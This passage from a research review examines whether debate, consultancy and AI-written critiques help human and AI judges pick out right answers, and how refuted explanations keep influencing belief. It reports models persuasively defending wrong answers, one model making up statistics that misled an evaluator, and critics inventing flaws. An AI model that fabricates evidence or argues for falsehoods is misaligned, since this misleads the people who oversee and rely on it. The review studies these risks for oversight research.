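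### Opposing arguments beside the source text

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers, with no replies. The questions were about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers wrote the arguments and chose short supporting quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had argued for, whether or not it was correct.

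The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations for both answers, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

Many judges may hardly have read the two arguments, which could total 1,000 characters. The median time per question was 54 seconds when judges saw only the quotations and 57 seconds when they also saw the arguments. In a follow-up survey, people who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than people who said they had ignored them.

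*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies and gave people more time. Professional writers wrote a counterargument to each argument. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. The payment rules made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%. The table shows their final judgments.

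| What judges saw | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Story and quotations, 60% rule** | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| **With arguments and replies, 60% rule** | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| **Story and quotations, 75% rule** | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| **With arguments and replies, 75% rule** | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments and replies made no significant difference under either rule. The stricter rule reduced mistakes, but mainly by making judges more cautious. When judges saw no arguments, they were right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer under the first rule and 83% under the second.

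A reply may not help an evaluator judge an argument, as one exchange shows. The question was what an alien ship cared about most. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other writer called this argument deceptive, reasoning that the masters were probably bounty hunters because they had set a trap. Someone who has not read the whole story can't easily tell which writer is being unfair.

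In these experiments, adding opposing arguments to a text and well-chosen quotations did not improve accuracy. No group saw a one-sided argument, so the experiments did not test whether two opposing arguments are better than one.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues made that comparison with the same kind of story, but the judges could not read it. The judges saw only what the advisers wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

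The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the adviser. The table shows how often the human judges were right, across 413 sessions.

| Advisers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 74% | 84% |
| **GPT-4** | 80% | 78% |

With human advisers, debate was better (p = 0.04). It was also quicker, with an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones. That gives a d′ (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 1.4 and a c (bias, with negative values meaning a tendency to agree) of about −0.5. With the same d′ and no tendency to agree, they would have been right about 76% of the time. Removing that tendency therefore explains only about two points of the ten-point gain from debate, and better discrimination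 probably explains most of the rest. This estimate is rough because the ten-point difference has a standard error of about five points.

The gap H − F, which determines how strongly training on the verdicts would favour right answers, was 0.48 in these consultancies and 0.68 in the debates.

Judges also gave the probability that each answer was right. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies with human advisers, so judges in those consultancies would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping. They were usually right, but this rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is 95% sure loses 0.07 points if she is right and 4.3 if she is wrong.

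Debate may have failed to help with GPT-4 because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges accepted only 13% of the wrong answers it defended as a consultant, so an opponent could prevent few further mistakes. Debate did help in later work with stronger advisers. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

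The researchers read every session with human advisers in which the judge was wrong. In about 13 of 25 mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In about 11 of 24 mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had left out important evidence from the story. In about eight of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could respond to her reasoning.

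The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The consultancies began about four months after the debates, the participant pool changed during that time, and six of the 19 participants were members of the research team.

The hidden text may also explain why debate helped here but not in Parrish's experiments. The judges couldn't read the story themselves, so an opponent could help just by quoting passages that a consultant would have left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also suggests that some of debate's gains in such experiments come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

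### Debates with nothing to look up

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments. In five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

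Each person first chose between two statements, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for research and then decided such flights were not viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude cited the Concorde airliner's entry into commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

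Participants in the debate groups read three rounds like this and then chose again. In consultancy, participants exchanged messages with a single copy of Claude that defended an assigned statement. Two of the debate groups later had a discussion, either with other participants or with two AI systems, but they gave a second answer before it began, so their answers up to that point provide two more tests of debate. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

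| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate only** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| **Debate, then discussion with people** | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| **Debate, then discussion with AI** | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
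| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The main result is the 16-point gain in the first row (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy did not improve with consultancy. But the debate-only group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. A group that starts below 50% by chance will also tend to rise if some people guess again.

The last two columns help with this problem. If people had switched at random, they would have abandoned right and wrong first answers equally often, which is roughly what happened in consultancy. In the three debate groups combined, 35% of people with a wrong first answer switched, compared with 16% of people with a right one. Debate therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Caution alone would have made them less willing to change either kind of answer.

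The combined figures also suggest the true gain is smaller than 16 points. Accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, an increase that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.001), but the researchers did not test this combination of groups.

The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is less certain, because only 80 people took part in consultancy. The difference in accuracy gains has a p-value of about 0.03 when consultancy is compared with the debate-only group, and about 0.10 when it is compared with all three debate groups. The contrast is clearest among people who began with the right answer, 44% of whom gave it up after consultancy. Having an opponent seems to have helped people keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones. Confidence also rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in the debate-only group (from 58 to 68), although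 accuracy did not.

A fifth group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The highest accuracy came from voting. After the experiment, the researchers sorted 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). Simple majority voting gave 43.1% and 62.5%. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, so the voting result is about what one would expect from the individual answers. After the debate, weighting votes by confidence gave the correct verdict in only two more groups than simple majority voting did. Talking to other participants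 after the debate made people more confident but did not improve accuracy.

The samples were modest. The researchers recruited about 690 people and excluded those who failed a question about the text or finished too quickly, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. The paper reports 507 participants, but the groups it lists add up to 493. No subject expert checked the statements.

The false side may also have been unusually hard to argue. The researchers required it to follow a general line of argument, so in the aviation debate it had to deny that anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. A reader who remembers Concorde can reject that claim without weighing the rest of the argument. An opponent might help less against a subtler falsehood. Even here, more than 40% of readers ended up with the wrong answer.

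Rahman and colleagues also found an advantage for debate when judges assessed claims about COVID-19, though practice and the selection of judges may have contributed to it.

### Hearing both sides without an exchange

Written two-sided explanations usually leave out the replies that a debate includes. The table shows what changed in three experiments when people saw both sides.

| Study | Comparison group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
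|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | One-sided explanation | 87% → 73% | 65% → 44% | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | One-sided explanation | 74% → 68% | 58% → 47% | 0.44 → 0.54 |
| **Recchia and colleagues** | Questioning the model without reading both arguments first | Little change | More than 20 points lower | Probably higher |

In the first two experiments, people mainly became more cautious. The third result looks more like better discrimination, since people seem to have rejected more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. But that row is a rough estimate from an unplanned analysis. Those participants could also question the model after reading its arguments, which may have helped them use those arguments.

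It is unclear how much the replies in a debate add to judges' accuracy. Parrish's judges answered once before reading the counterarguments and again afterwards. Under the 60% rule, they were right 72.8% of the time before and 72.2% after.

An experiment with an AI judge had a similar result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate case for each answer but no replies. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge a case for both answers. The judge was also about as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates.

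### AI judges who hear only one side

In Carro and colleagues' study, debates helped AI judges less consistently than they helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models could probably answer many of the questions correctly without the debates, so they had little room to improve and could still be persuaded to switch to wrong answers.

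Elasky and colleagues studied a different kind of debate in May 2026. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic then chose whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right.

When the judges heard only the defence, they recognised right solutions more often but also approved more wrong ones, and accepting too many solutions was their main error. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. The critic therefore helped these judges tell right solutions from wrong ones, whereas most of the two-sided explanations given to people just made them more cautious.

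In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate had no effect. These judges also checked less when they had a critic. In one pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It took the critic's opinion as evidence and summarized it. People might do the same with an AI critic they trust, though this experiment can't show whether they do.

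The critic's first message produced the whole benefit. Further replies from both sides changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the three pairs where debate helped.

### Written critiques

Evaluators may not need a debate if a single critique is enough. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, although the story ended with the words "Minecraft Steve". The critique noted that the setting was a video game.

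People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped with mistakes that models and people had made naturally, and with summaries that people had written to mislead, where people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise.

These results are evidence that critiques can expose errors people would otherwise miss. But the number of flaws people find doesn't show how often they would accept a summary, since someone who objects to everything will find many real flaws and also reject good work. The models in this study had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. The researchers also trained them to estimate whether a summary had a flaw, which could help decide when to ask for a critique.

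Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues as evidence that critiques help people find bugs in code, but add that critics can invent problems. The closest evidence here on how such false objections affect people is Palta and colleagues' experiment with everyday questions, in which GPT-4o's objections lowered the ratings of right answers as well as wrong ones.

None of the studies of human evaluators covered here measures both how many wrong answers people catch with a model's critique and how many right answers they reject because of it, so it is unclear whether critiques help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

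The balance also depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a critic objects to 75% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Objections to wrong answers** | 150 | 38 |
| **Objections to right answers** | 160 | 190 |
| **Share of objections that are justified** | 48% | 16% |

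An evaluator who trusted every objection to the better model's answers would reject 190 right answers to catch 38 wrong ones. To do better, she has to judge the objections. Saunders and colleagues assume that this is easier than judging the answer, as when a programmer confirms a bug that someone else has found. It is easier with the Minecraft story, because the reader only has to look at the last two words. But if a critic objects that a diagnosis doesn't fit the patient, a reader without medical training may be no better able to judge the objection than the diagnosis.

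## Does a wrong explanation keep its influence after it is refuted?

An evaluator may agree with a good critique and reject the answer, but still use parts of the explanation afterwards. Psychologists call this lasting effect of refuted information on later judgments "continued influence". Most of their experiments use invented news reports, so applying the results to AI explanations takes some inference.

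### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students the story as a booklet of 13 short messages. According to one message, a short circuit in a closet caused the fire. In the next, a police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The investigator also sends a correction saying that the closet was empty.

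The students later answered ten questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. Students who had read about the paint and gas, and then read the correction several messages later, gave 3.5 such answers on average, compared with 1.3 for students who had never read about them. More than 90% of the students who received a correction remembered it.

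Correcting the claim immediately did not help. Students who read the correction on the next page gave 4.0 such answers. This counts against the idea that corrections fail only because readers have already drawn conclusions from the claim and cannot trace them all. Johnson and Seifert (1994) report the same result from two experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, which much of the later research builds on.

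A correction works better when it supplies another cause. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave versions of the story to 81 students. For some, the correction came with a report that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table shows the average number of answers that fitted each cause.

| What students read | Paint and gas | Arson |
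|---|---|---|
| **Paint and gas, no correction** | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| **Paint and gas, then correction** | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| **Paint and gas, then correction and rags** | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| **Rags only** | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. With the rags added, the number of answers based on paint and gas fell from 4.14 to 2.60, close to the level among students who had never read about either. Judging by the paper's test of all four groups, chance would very rarely produce a drop this large.

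Some of the continued influence may be sensible. Paper and envelopes don't easily explain explosions and toxic fumes, so a student could reasonably suspect that the correction was mistaken. Students also relied on the paint and gas much less when the question was direct. In another experiment in the 1993 paper, 64.5% of students mentioned these materials at least once without contradicting the claim, but only 13.1% named them when asked what was responsible for the fire. (Both figures include students who never received a correction.)

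### A missing cause or a memory failure?

One theory is that readers build a mental model of the event in which causes lead to effects. The paint and gas explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. If a correction removes the paint and gas without offering another cause, such as the rags, readers go on using the old one because they have nothing else that makes sense of the story.

Johnson and Seifert found that paint and gas influenced people's answers when they could explain the fire, and that merely reading about them had much less effect. In one version of the story, a shop across the street sold paint and gas, and the closet was empty from the start. Most students (80%) remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers based on paint and gas. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.40 after a correction and 3.88 without one.

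The other main theory is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. As Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe it in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, the false claim stays in memory and can come to mind automatically. The reader then has to recall the correction strongly enough to suppress the claim. Someone could know that the closet was empty and still fail to recall that when a question mentions explosions.

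These experiments cannot separate the two theories well, because the rags both supply a missing cause and give readers another answer that comes easily to mind. But the theories suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap, a critic should say what is true as well as what is wrong. If the problem is retrieval, repeating the correction or reminding people of it just before they judge should help.

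### Reasons that outlast the evidence

Explanations may be especially hard to undo because they give people reasons that don't depend on the original evidence. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* with a question about firefighters and risk that Hirt and Markman later reused.

In the second of two experiments, 60 students read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. Half of the students read a version in which the risk-taker succeeded, and the other half read one in which the cautious firefighter did. Some students then wrote an explanation of the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success. The researchers told these students, and others who had not written an explanation, that both cases were fictitious and that chance had decided which version they read. A third group was not told this.

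All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. The table shows the predicted percentage for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones.

| | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told the cases were fictitious** | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| **Told, after writing an explanation** | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
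| **Told, no written explanation** | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap would have been close to zero if students had fully discarded the fictitious cases, but it was 45% of its original size among those who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had. Across the study's three measures combined, writing an explanation made the belief more persistent (p < 0.01). On one of the measures taken separately, the difference could be due to chance. Each figure in the table comes from only ten students.

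The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth. Writing an explanation may have strengthened the initial belief, as other experiments would suggest, without making it harder to correct.

The students' explanations show how a belief could survive refutation. Many who explained why risk-taking helps described a firefighter who enters a burning building to save people while a cautious colleague stands by. That reason sounds just as good after students learn that the two cases were fictitious. In the first experiment, students who wrote general reasons like this kept their beliefs more than students who only restated the cases. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

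Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, because even a fictitious case can draw attention to a real cause. But the students had started from similar views and the cases moved them in opposite directions, so they could not all have moved closer to the truth.

An AI explanation gives the evaluator such reasons. In Wen and colleagues' study, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up about the economic benefits of open-access journals. Even if a critic had shown that the statistics were made up, the evaluator might still have found it plausible that free access helps the economy. This is an inference from the firefighter experiment, in which students wrote their own explanations, and people may hold on to those more firmly than to ones they read.

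### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

The effect reported in the original warehouse study was probably too large. According to Laurent and colleagues, students in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article who had read the false claim differed from those who had not by 1.52 standard deviations. In Laurent and colleagues' replication with 44 French speakers, the difference was 0.69 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. Participants in the replication divided 60 points among possible answers. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 points to answers based on the claim, and the others gave 15.8.

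The effect seems to be smaller still in the wider literature. Laurent and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky as showing that false information generally has only a small influence after it is corrected, and that this influence varies with the circumstances. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy in which corrections moderately reduced belief in false information.

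Like supplying another cause, repeating the correction can reduce a refuted explanation's influence, according to research that Laurent and colleagues cite. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested a detailed warning about this effect, given before people read anything, and found that it helped only partly.

Explaining the effect afterwards was more successful in one early study. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false scores on a new task. The scores still influenced how the students saw their own ability after they learned that the researchers had set the scores in advance. But when the researchers also discussed how such impressions persist, the students generally gave up the false beliefs. Those beliefs were about the students' own abilities, so the method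 might work less well for a claim about medicine or history.

Supplying another cause also carries a risk for AI oversight, because a critic who is mistaken about the right answer could replace one error with another. The report of the rags was true within the story, but a false alternative might have displaced the paint and gas explanation just as well.

### What people learn from a wrong explanation

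An evaluator can also pick up false ideas when she accepts a right answer. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

Participants first classified six buildings by architectural style on their own. They then classified 12 more, either alone or with answers from GPT-4o, and ended with another six alone. The AI's answers were always right. Some of the participants who saw them also saw a correct explanation, while others saw an incorrect one that attributed features of another style to the building. Each group had 40 people.

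At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. The first column of the table is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy before | Accuracy during | Accuracy after | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| **AI's answer** | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
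| **Answer and correct explanation** | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| **Answer and incorrect explanation** | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. People who had seen incorrect explanations were 9.2 points less accurate afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and they had already been 6.7 points less accurate before receiving any help. Their accuracy improved by 11.2 points, compared with 13.7 for people who saw correct explanations and 13.8 for people who saw only the AI's answers.

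The researchers also point to the drop in accuracy once the AI was gone, which was larger in the group with incorrect explanations than in the group with no AI. But the AI's answers were always right, so losing them would have lowered accuracy even among people who had learned a great deal. The drop was almost the same for people who had seen its answers without explanations.

The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations learned to recognise the buildings about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, but scored 7.8 points lower when describing what distinguishes the styles (p = 0.046). They did not score significantly lower than people who had seen correct explanations, or than people who had worked without the AI.

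Nobody told the participants that any explanation was wrong, so the study measures what people learn from incorrect explanations, not what remains after a correction. Spitzer and colleagues say future research should test whether corrective feedback can reduce or reverse the harm. The idea that a refuted AI explanation keeps some of its influence is therefore this report's inference from the warehouse and firefighter experiments.

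### Measuring what a rebuttal leaves behind

If the inference is right, an evaluator who reads an explanation and then a rebuttal may judge the answer differently than if she had never read the explanation. Testing this requires a comparison with evaluators who never see the explanation. That comparison is difficult because a good rebuttal also contains evidence against the answer, so it could lower acceptance below the starting point even if the explanation still had an effect.

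In Palta and colleagues' study of everyday questions, a text supporting a wrong answer still raised its rating when people also read a text against it. People who read both texts rated wrong answers higher than people who read only the opposing text, by 0.54 points in one set of questions and 0.28 in the other. Their ratings were about the same as those of people who read neither, so the two texts seem to have offset each other. This does not necessarily show that a refuted explanation keeps its influence, because the opposing text did not refute the supporting one, and readers may have reasonably given some weight to each. If a rebuttal proves that a ranking or quotation is false, however, readers should give that claim no weight.

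The most useful comparison group would therefore read the evidence in the rebuttal but not the explanation. Researchers would have to word this group's text carefully, because a rebuttal can introduce the claim it denies. Laurent and colleagues describe an attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers to replicate the warehouse experiment. The control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original claim. For the claim about Joe Torre, the control text could say that he ranks fifth in wins without mentioning that anyone had ranked him third.

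A study should also ask about more than the refuted answer. In the warehouse experiments, few students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what had caused the fire, but many mentioned them when answering other questions. Similarly, an evaluator might reject a wrong diagnosis after reading a rebuttal, but still rely on the false reason given for it when she judges the next patient's diagnosis.
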